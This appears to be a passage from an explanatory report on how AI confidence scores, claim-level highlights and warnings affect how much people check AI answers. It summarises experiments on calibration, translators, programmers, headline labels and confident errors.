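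The researchers also tried having people review only the cases where the assistant was not confident. The table shows the average time across all statements, including those that nobody looked at.

| Who decides | Right | Seconds of human work per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the score | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People, with the score | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| The AI when confident; people otherwise, with the score | 74.9% | 20.0 |
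| The AI when confident; people otherwise, without the score | 74.7% | 16.0 |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about cut the time spent by 59% to 67%, while showing people the confidence score and leaving every decision to them cut it by 8%. Most of the saving therefore came from a rule that stopped people from checking, and very little came from how they responded to the score. Jain and colleagues also found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone.

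This kind of rule suits low stakes, because roughly a fifth of the AI's decisions were wrong even in the confident groups. Accepting those errors is reasonable with 35 cents at stake on each statement, but it would be reckless if each error meant ten hours lost, as in Lijo's case. The score was well calibrated, but GPT-4o often could not give a reliable answer, so few statements were safe enough to leave unchecked at high stakes.

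People did just as well when they saw only one of three values (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) instead of the exact score. They were right 72.5% of the time and made about the same effort. A calibrated scale with three levels may be enough for people to decide how much to check.

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, by contrast, displays that included the AI's verdict and confidence caused people to rely on it too much, while search results and quoted evidence alone did not. The results may differ because Agarwal's participants saw only a probability, knew what it meant and learned the correct answer each time. A verdict may be more persuasive than a probability, particularly if people never find out when it was wrong. Neither group tested this explanation directly, so it is hard to predict whether users of a new assistant would check too much or too little when it displayed high confidence.

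Unnecessary checking reduces accuracy more when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced GPT-4o. The newer model alone classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. People who saw its calibrated scores but made every decision themselves would be right only 83.0% of the time, assuming they responded to the scores as participants did in 2024. If people decided only the 13.9% of statements with the most doubtful scores and the model decided the rest, accuracy would be 86.7%, just 0.3 percentage points above the model alone. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

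Judging a single statement is much simpler than using a chat assistant. A similar experiment with a chat assistant would have to record every source people consulted, including those they found themselves. Yazan and colleagues did this with a browser extension, but they varied how warm the chatbot sounded, not how sure. Most people who began the survey dropped out because they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may check differently from everyone else.

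## Marking the doubtful parts of a long answer

Chat assistants often reply with several paragraphs, which leaves the user with dozens of claims to check instead of one. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, studied biographies and short factual articles that contained about 25 claims each. If each of 25 claims has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the answer has a 60% chance of containing no errors. An assistant that reported 60% confidence in the whole answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the user would still have to search 25 claims for an average of 0.5 errors.

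Stating the share of claims that are right does not help much either, because readers still can't tell which ones are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in the study, got about 72% of its claims about people right, so a typical biography contained seven errors. Programmers have the same complaint about code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed 30 programmers a design with one score for a whole piece of AI-written code, and most reacted badly. One said, "if it is not 100 percent correct, we still need to debug it".

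### Scoring each claim

Bouchard and colleagues describe a procedure that most systems for scoring long answers share. A language model first splits the answer into short claims. The system then scores each claim, and uses the scores to rank the claims, remove the worst or calculate an average for the answer. The scoring method that did best overall was one of the simplest. It applies the test of agreement among repeated answers to single claims, with a second, smaller model estimating how likely it is that each new answer implies the claim:

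confidence in a claim = (1/m) × Σ P(new answer j implies the claim)

where m is the number of new answers. A birthplace that appears in nine answers out of ten will score high, and one that appears only once will score low. The researchers used ten new answers, but found hardly any benefit beyond five.

They tested this and other methods on 900 requests to five models, which answered from memory. The best method's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and subject. Scoring whole sentences was less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.72. Sentences are also a poor unit to mark because they combine several claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72% of its claims in the biographies right, but only 46% of its sentences. A perfect system would therefore have had to mark more than half of the sentences, including many correct details.

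Users can shorten a check by using these scores, but they will miss some errors. When the researchers kept only the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims with the highest scores, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. At those rates, a user who checked the 50 most doubtful claims out of 100 would reach about 23 of the 28 errors and leave about five in the other 50. The scores were better at ranking claims than at estimating the probability that each claim was correct.

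A system could delete the doubtful half instead of marking it, but it would lose about 27 correct claims along with the 23 wrong ones. Readers might not object. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared several ways of presenting doubtful content to 148 people and found that hiding it raised trust more than the alternatives without making the answers seem worse. But readers who don't know a claim is missing can't decide to look it up.

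Splitting the text into claims can also be difficult. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, point out that people and models divide the same text into different facts, for instance when it is unclear whose car "her car" is. A claim can also lose its meaning when it is separated from the surrounding text. One method that Bouchard and colleagues tested turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. From "Katherine Ryan was an actor", it might ask what her profession was. She is also a comedian and a writer, so the model could give different answers that are all correct.

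### Labels compared with a list of what to check

Even with a good ranking, the user still has to work out what might be wrong with a claim and how to check it. *U-Lens* is meant to help with both. Its designers first watched 12 people read long AI answers and mark whatever they doubted. The readers marked single dates, paragraphs, and conflicts between two sentences. In one conflict, the first sentence had people observing an object in 1054, and a later one gave 1968 as the date it was first detected.

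The interface therefore marks words, sentences, passages and possible contradictions. For everything except contradictions, it calculates a priority score from the model's uncertainty while writing, using a formula fitted to 7,059 graded pieces of text. It lists the marked items in order of priority. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what may be wrong, such as a confused location, and suggests a way to check it, such as searching the web or asking a different model.

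For the evaluation, 18 people prepared background material for an imaginary teammate. Each worked on two long answers, one with U-Lens and one with a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. The labels came from the same scoring formula. People had five checks for each answer, and for each check they could open the relevant Wikipedia page, question a model, put off the decision or rely on their own knowledge.

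| | Labels on sentences | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Time to carry out one check | 3.52 minutes | 2.65 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the passages checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand, on a seven-point scale | 5.56 | 3.94 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of five | 2.75 | 3.59 |

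All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments, which could be due to chance. People with U-Lens saved 6.5 minutes, about 4.4 of them by doing each of the five checks faster. They took the main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they were not simply obeying the cards. Ten of the 18 said the cards helped them decide what to ask a model or what to look for on a web page.

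Both groups had a confidence signal, so the experiment does not show how much time either signal saves compared with none. It shows how much work remains when an interface provides only confidence labels. People with labels still had to choose among many marked sentences and guess which part of each was doubtful. One participant asked of a low-confidence sentence, "what exactly are you questioning?" U-Lens introduced the ranking, the smaller marks and the explanations together, so the experiment cannot show which helped most.

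With U-Lens, nearly all of the checks went to passages that contained an error, yet people still misjudged more than a quarter of the passages they checked. Because people were limited to five checks, the study can't show how many errors they would have left in the text if they had been free to continue.

U-Lens would probably raise more false alarms in ordinary use than it did in this study, where 92% of the passages people inspected with it contained an error. In a separate test of the scoring formula, only about 19% of the passages had errors, and the AUROC was 0.73, which is too low to produce a list with so few false alarms. For the study, the researchers had screened out answers that were nearly flawless or overwhelmingly wrong, and the list also included contradictions, which the separate test did not cover.

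The interface also created work. Eight participants found the cards repetitive or too full of information, and one noted that reading them took time. Some worried about what the system had not marked. One said that, when not in a hurry, they would spend extra effort looking for problems outside the marked text, so U-Lens could increase their work. Six were concerned that jumping between marks broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole answer. This would matter to someone trying to learn the subject, though it may not matter to someone correcting dates.

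### Translators and suspected errors

Professional translators often correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, and the work is easy to time. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recorded the keystrokes of 24 professionals as they corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some translators saw no highlights, while others saw suspected errors highlighted. The highlights came from one of three sources: a model trained to find mistakes, the translation system's own uncertainty, or the words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

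None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, not even those based on other professionals' corrections. A translator's usual speed mattered more, and the type of text also made a difference. Two thirds of the translators who had seen highlights were slower on medical abstracts than on a later set of texts without highlights, some taking twice as long. The same share were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. The researchers suggest that translators stopped to check terminology when they saw highlights in medical texts, while highlights in social media posts pointed to awkward wording that they could fix at once.

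The researchers had planted 13 serious mistakes, such as reversed numbers or a missing "not", and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. But most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes".

The logs support that complaint. Translators changed only 20% to 37% of the highlighted text, depending on the language and the source of the highlights. Overall, translators working in Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as those without, while those working in Dutch changed about a third less. Only three translators worked with each kind of highlight in each language, so individual habits may explain part of these differences.

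The translators' job probably also limited the time they could save, because they were responsible for the entire text and had to read every sentence, marked or not. U-Lens users had only five checks, so a list could replace much of their search. For someone who has to read everything, a highlight is mostly a second chance to notice an error. It may improve the work, but it saves time only if it makes correcting errors faster.

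### Programmers and two kinds of doubt

The usefulness of a highlight depends on what its score measures. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two scores in an experiment in which 30 programmers each corrected three short pieces of AI-written code, with a limit of ten minutes per piece. One piece had no highlights, another had highlights on the tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on the tokens that a programmer was most likely to change.

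| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tasks that reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests the final code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when the interface highlighted likely edits than when it highlighted low-probability tokens. They also typed less with likely edits highlighted than with no highlights, and were somewhat faster, though the difference in speed narrowly missed statistical significance. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, since it cut off fewer people when the interface highlighted likely edits.

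Highlighting low-probability tokens did not help because a correct token can have a low probability when others would work as well. The highlights often fell on the names of new variables or the word that starts a function, and missed obvious errors. Programmers mostly ignored these highlights, changing 26% of the tokens with them and 23% without. When the highlights marked the tokens likely to be edited, programmers changed 65% of those tokens, compared with 47% without highlights.

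To make the likely-edit highlights, the researchers had six other programmers correct each of the same three pieces of code, then highlighted what at least four of them had changed, so the highlights were close to an answer key. A system for new code would have to predict those changes and would be less accurate, so the experiment shows more about what good highlights could achieve than about what a current product would.

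Even these highlights left programmers with work to do, because they showed where a problem was but not what it was. One participant didn't know whether to delete the highlighted code or add to it. On average, programmers were neutral about how useful the highlights were.

### Colouring a chatbot's answer

People may like highlights that do not help them check. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked 208 IBM employees, in two experiments of 104 people each, to rate different ways of marking a chatbot's answer. The answers contained deliberate errors and appeared beside a reliable source text. Participants most liked the design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red (doubtful) to green (well supported).

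In the first experiment, this design made the answer's accuracy seem easier to judge, raising the ease rating from 4.29 to 4.74 out of seven. In the second, which used other questions, the rise from 4.81 to 5.03 could have been due to chance. Putting a number on every word made judging seem harder, with a rating of 3.57. Participants did not have to check anything, so the experiments cannot show whether the colours saved time or helped people catch errors.

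Colour raised trust in both experiments, even though about half of the first answer was wrong. People may reasonably trust an assistant more if it marks its own errors. Trust rose among people who had already noticed that the answer was inaccurate and fell among the few who had thought it accurate, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. The colours were more reliable than a real system's would be, because the researchers produced them by comparing the answers with correct text.

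*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an experiment in which people made three decisions with an AI search tool that gave them potentially unreliable information on the third. For that decision, they made 2.2 queries on average with no highlights, 3.0 when the tool highlighted low-confidence information, and 3.6 when it highlighted both low- and high-confidence information. They also took longer to decide with highlights. The highlights therefore added work on a decision that needed more checking.

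Marks can also make people doubt too much. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, however, word-by-word scores made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

### What makes a mark worth following

The time a mark saves depends on how often it is right and how long it takes to check:

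minutes of checking per error reached = minutes per check / share of checks that reach an error

In the U-Lens study, about 65% of checks reached an error with labels and 97% with U-Lens's ranked list. Dividing the time per check by these shares gives 5.4 minutes per error with labels and 2.7 with U-Lens. More accurate marks contributed more to the saving than faster checks did.

Systems that check claims automatically are often less precise. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested an AI that compared each claim in a medical answer with passages from official guidelines. Of the claims it rejected, 45% to 51% were actually wrong, so a person following its marks would check about two claims for every error found. Deciding whether a passage contradicts a claim is difficult because the two may concern different patients or use different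 units.

Frequent false alarms can make readers slower and less accurate. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) describes an experiment in which 1,337 online workers classified documents with the help of highlighted passages. The workers decided faster mainly when at least two thirds of the highlights were good, and bad highlights could lower their accuracy. A few good highlights among mostly bad ones slowed workers down more than entirely bad ones did, perhaps because people could learn to ignore highlights that were never useful.

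Marks are easiest to make precise when they cover a narrow question, such as whether a quotation matches its source. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed stories about climate change with an assistant that quoted research documents. A program compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely the words matched. Clicking the underline opened the document at the quoted passage. Of the 84 yellow and red quotations, 79 were wrong, and most of those were invented or attributed to the wrong source. The researchers did not review the green ones, so they do not know how many errors the program missed.

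With the underlines, people made more brief visits to the sources (1.31 per person instead of 0.35) and pointed at each doubtful quotation more often than at each green one. They did not find checking detectably easier. Since they had 20 minutes for each task either way, the study can't show whether the underlines would have saved time.

The same approach could help with claims that paraphrase a source. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a system that hides words in a summary and tries to predict them from the source text alone. If it can't, it marks the words as doubtful and points to the part of the source they should match. In one example, a law applies to employers with "four to fifteen" employees according to the source, but "twenty or more" according to the summary. A reader who sees the two phrases together can tell in seconds that the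 summary is wrong, and already has the correction.

However, showing evidence can mislead people if it only makes the answer look well supported. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question that their answers relied on. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise correct answers faster and more accurately, but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones. An answer can use every highlighted fact and still reach the wrong conclusion. The U-Lens cards instead gave people a possible error to look for. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same answers.

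## When relying on the signal fails

A confidence signal saves checking time only if users leave some answers unchecked, so the errors they miss are often in answers the assistant gave with high confidence. The saving can also disappear later if users misread the signal, stop trusting it or stop reading it.

### Errors the assistant is sure about

Suppose an assistant states 99% confidence in each of 80 answers and the user checks none of them. If that confidence is accurate, the user should expect 0.8 errors. If only 95% of the answers are right, there will be four. With Lijo's numbers, the user then spends about 710 fewer minutes checking than someone who knew the true rate, but loses about 1,250 minutes overall. The difference in accuracy is also hard to notice, since a random sample of ten of these answers would contain no errors about 60% of the time.

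Better calibration would replace 99% with 95%, but would not show which four answers are wrong. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors were among the claims that looked safest. They split answers from Qwen3-14B, a small open model, into short claims and compared each claim with 20 other answers to the same question. A claim's uncertainty score was the share of those answers that contradicted it, leaving out any that did not mention it. Five people who had not seen the scores checked 2,000 claims against outside sources. Only 5.8% of the claims with scores below 0.2 were wrong, but this group was so large that it contained about a quarter of all errors.

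A model that has learned something false may repeat the mistake every time. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) recommends letting the model look up facts and correcting what it has stored. These fixes may not be enough, because *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can be wrong with high certainty even when they have the right knowledge.

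*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases by asking the same question in about ten ways. If any version gets a correct answer, the model has the knowledge, and a change of wording may fix the error. If none does, the model probably needs outside information. Someone has to know the right answer to run this test, so it helps developers more than users. The paper also tests 14 published methods for detecting or reducing errors, and the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. As assistants get better at admitting uncertainty, a growing share of their remaining errors will therefore be confident ones, which detectors tend to miss.

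Leading models differ widely in how often they make confident errors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and give a confidence level. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% and 0.4% of all their answers. The rate was 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model named the right person 5% of the time, so at least about half of its confident answers must have been wrong.

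A confident error can even lead users to give up a right answer they already had. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles alone, then showed them advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. When it was confident in right answers and unsure of wrong ones, its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. When this pattern was reversed, the gain was only 2 points. An index of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice was more than three times as high when the AI was confident.

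The two kinds of advice came with different puzzles, in a fixed order, so the puzzles may explain part of the gap. The participants were also members of the public, so this experiment can't show whether doctors or lawyers would resist a confident error better in their own field.

A random audit of the confident answers is the most direct protection. If 5% of them are wrong, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But the same audit finds an error nearly half the time even if only 1% are wrong, so distinguishing 95% accuracy from 99% takes a larger sample. Sánchez recommends requiring a "receipt" for every claim, meaning a link to a supporting document. Unlike a confidence score, a receipt gives the person who signs a report something to check before signing.

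### What people conclude from a missing warning

A warning on one item may make people trust items that have no warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated 24 headlines, half of them false. Some people saw no warnings, while others saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines.

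On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But the perceived accuracy of false headlines without the label rose to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. These effects are small, though the increases were about a third as large as the decrease. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said it meant that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

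A bolder warning had larger effects. In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and one group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false ones. Without stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. With stamps, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped false headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. The stamps still reduced the overall rate for false headlines to about 21%. If both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased that rate. But the effect on unstamped headlines would probably shrink if stamps were rarer, because a missing stamp would be weaker evidence that a headline was true.

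Trusting unmarked items more is partly reasonable. In the second experiment, 80% of the unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Similarly, if an assistant's warnings are any good, its unmarked answers are more likely to be right, and users save time by trusting them more. But users are wrong to assume that someone has checked those answers.

Pennycook and colleagues remedied this problem by also stamping most of the true headlines "TRUE". People then had no reason to think that an unstamped headline had passed a check, and they became slightly less willing to share it than if there had been no stamps. An assistant could likewise distinguish claims it doubts, claims it has compared with a source and claims it has not assessed. The comparison would have to be reliable, because reassuring marks can also mislead, as the highlighted facts did in Nguyen and colleagues'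 experiment.

Nobody appears to have tested the implied truth effect directly with marks on AI answers, though some users of U-Lens worried about errors in the unmarked text. The closest evidence is mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe misinformation that came with ordinary, unlabelled images. It also cites a study of labels on headlines that found no such effect. In the 2024 experiment with hedged medical answers, impersonal hedges seemed to make people spend less time on the plain answers, as the effect would predict, but first-person hedges seemed to make people warier of every answer.

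### When the questions change

An assistant can be well calibrated on one kind of question and badly calibrated on another. Sánchez asked GPT-5.6 Sol 102 questions about images of charts and tables, in addition to his questions about financial documents. On the images, its stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. On the documents, its confidence averaged about the same, but the grader marked only 83% of its answers right. Someone who had tested the model only on charts and tables would have expected about a sixth as many errors on the documents as the grader found.

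*BAS* (2026) found a similar pattern across models. The larger ones had almost no calibration error on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, but even leading models were severely overconfident on harder tests. Good calibration on a four-option exam is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated when a user relies on it to recall an obscure fact.

Reliability can also fall when the questions stay the same but the working conditions change. When Sánchez added many irrelevant documents to the folder, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.5%, and Claude Fable 5's from 89.4% to 77.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by only four percentage points. An organisation that chose its confidence cut-off using a tidy test folder could let through far more errors when its real folders are cluttered.

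How an assistant reached an answer may warn users of errors that its stated confidence does not. In the cluttered folder, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used up its search allowance and had to answer with what it had. Only 44% of those answers were right, compared with 88% of the others. The answers it gave after running out made up a fifth of the total, so a user who checked only those would reach 14 of its 26 errors. The warning was weaker for Fable 5, which ran out of searches on more than half of the questions. Its answers were right 72% of the time when it ran out and 87% of the time when it didn't.

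The usual remedy is to grade a separate sample of answers for each kind of question and each set of working conditions. Until that sample exists, new kinds of work need full review, which is how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics handled injury reports that mentioned Covid. A person using a general assistant can't grade samples this way, and is better off treating its confidence percentages on an unfamiliar subject as a rough guide.

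### After a few bad scores

Users who see the signal fail may stop relying on it even where it works. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment and then learned the result. The questions were about invented facts, so participants couldn't look up the answers and the score was their main guide.

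For one group, the AI's confidence scores were a good guide throughout. The AI was right about 70% of the time, with confidence of 45–85% on right answers and 20–55% on wrong ones. A second group saw ten questions like these, then five that the AI got wrong with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more like the first ten. A third group had the same sequence, except that the AI got the middle five right with confidence of 40% or less.

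The confident errors reduced trust more. People who saw them bet five cents on average, compared with seven in the group with good scores throughout, and judged correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. Right answers with low confidence lowered people's bets much less. Yet the two kinds of bad score reduced later earnings by similar amounts. People earned 4.0 cents per question after confident errors and 4.2 after right answers with low confidence, compared with 5.2 for people who saw neither.

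In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors shown | Cents earned per question afterwards | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five or more confident errors, people gradually got better again at judging when the AI was right, but they kept betting less than people who had seen none. People who reacted the same way to a real assistant would keep checking answers that the signal correctly marks as safe, so the signal would save them less work.

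That caution was a mistake only in hindsight, because the participants could not have known that the bad scores were over. Someone whose assistant has just been confidently wrong five times has good reason to doubt the next score. The game also lasted less than seven minutes on average and revealed each result immediately. Warren and colleagues likewise found that trust fell sharply after people learned of an error, but in ordinary use people often never learn of errors, and long gaps between uses may let mistrust fade.

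Making an assistant routinely underconfident would prevent some confident errors, but it could also lead people to reject correct advice. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, most people who had first chosen a wrong answer switched to the right one when correct advice came with high confidence, but most stayed wrong when it came with low confidence.

Telling users which kind of question the scores failed on may help. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics questions and showed confident errors on only one kind, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. Mistrust spread to the unaffected kind, but people still partly distinguished between the two.

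### Too many warnings

People may stop reading warnings that are usually false alarms, and false alarms make up a larger share of warnings as assistants improve. Suppose a signal flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong, it flags 16 wrong answers and eight right ones, so one warning in three is false. If two are wrong, it flags 1.6 wrong answers and 9.8 right ones on average, so about six warnings in seven are false.

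With Lijo's figures, the user should still spend about 14 minutes checking each flagged answer, because there is a 14% chance of losing ten hours. But few people are likely to keep this up when most warnings are false. In earlier experiments, programmers and translators ignored many highlights that did not mark real mistakes.

Most experiments with AI confidence last under an hour, which is too short to show whether people stop reading warnings over weeks of use. Standing disclaimers suggest they might. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* notes that the major assistants all warn users to double-check, yet users often accept wrong answers without doing so. A notice that never changes can't show users which answers to check, so they have little reason to keep reading it.

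Warning less often makes each warning more credible but leaves more errors unmarked. The table shows the effect of different cut-offs on Zhang and colleagues' 2,000 claims, based on the error rates their human checkers found.

| Mark claims with an uncertainty score of at least | Claims marked | Marked claims that are wrong | Share of all errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 438 | 64% | 24% |
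| 0.4 | 316 | 75% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 250 | 83% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 169 | 88% | 60% |

The highest cut-off produces few false alarms, but it leaves more than half of the errors in text that readers may assume is safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cut-off of about 0.3 for medical or legal work, 0.5 for customer service and 0.7 for creative writing. Better scores would only partly ease this trade-off, because in 40 of the 45 false alarms the researchers examined, the model's answers really had disagreed about a true claim.

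Users could also set the cut-off themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw word-by-word scores could use a control to hide marks below a level they chose. Some found the marks a useful "attention guide", but reactions were divided, and the experiment did not test the control separately.

### People who cannot tell

Even a correct warning fails if the user checks the answer and misses the error. Suppose an answer has a 42% chance of being wrong, and the user checks it and finds no error. If the user's checks catch nine errors in ten, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to about 7%. If they catch only half, it falls to about 27%. A user who thinks they catch nine in ten but catches only half would pass on answers about four times as likely to be wrong as they believe.

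*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants also worked on four mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. They got 95.2% of answers right on a simple percentage problem and 47.8% on the hardest, which asked for the best solution under several constraints.

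On that problem, people's confidence that their answer was correct exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Their confidence that they could prove it correct was 13.8 points lower, which would still put it about 21 points above their accuracy.

This is weak evidence, because the samples were small, many participants changed between surveys and there was no comparison group. The researchers also put the questions about these beliefs only to people who had used ChatGPT on a problem, so the figures for belief and accuracy may describe different people. The study can't show that using AI caused the overconfidence.

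In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw no uncertainty scores were 82.0% accurate when the AI was right and 52.8% accurate when it was wrong. Their confidence in their own answers fell only from 4.48 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. One participant reported "carefully verifying information through web search" and being very confident, but got only half of the yes-or-no questions right, the same as guessing would on average.

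Making the assistant's confidence more accurate does not solve this problem. The user needs evidence that is easier to judge, or help from someone better able to judge it. An organisation can find out who needs help by planting known errors in the work and counting how many each reviewer catches. It can also use these measured catch rates in place of the reviewers' own estimates.

### When a flawed signal still helps

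Even with these failures, users can be better off with a signal, depending on what they would have done without it. Suppose the assistant with 80 overrated answers also gives 20 answers that it correctly rates at 70%. Ten of the 100 answers are wrong, four of the 80 and six of the 20. The table uses Lijo's figures to show the total minutes lost, including those from later damage. In both columns with a signal, the user checks the 20 doubtful answers for the best length of time.

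| What the user did before | No signal | Signal, skipping the 80 answers | Signal, knowing the 80 are 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked nothing | 6,000 | 2,917 | 1,667 |
| Checked every answer for 12.3 minutes | 1,834 | 2,917 | 1,667 |

The flawed signal halves the loss for a user who had been checking nothing, because it helps them find most of the errors. A careful user who believes the 99% figure and stops checking those answers ends up worse off. Once users know the true rate, both do better with the signal than without it, though the careful user gains only 167 minutes.

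For the careful user, skipping the 80 answers is better than having no signal as long as fewer than about 2.5% of them are wrong, which is more than twice the stated 1%. If the stakes are lower and a missed error loses the user one hour instead of ten, an answer isn't worth checking at either a 1% or a 5% chance of error, so the inaccurate figure doesn't affect the user's decision.

These calculations assume that the confidence scores at least rank the answers usefully. If they don't, users gain nothing by checking the low-scoring answers first and may still skip checks they needed. Taking the scores literally can also be worse than having no scores, as it would have been for the five models that did worse than guessing in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test.

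A badly inflated confidence signal does the least harm when something else determines whether the answer is right. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances of solving Khaitan and colleagues' geometry problems, and repeatedly treated a promising simplification as a full solution. But the researchers had every accepted solution checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The overconfidence could waste time on problems the model couldn't solve, but nobody had to rely on the model's confidence to judge whether a proof was correct.
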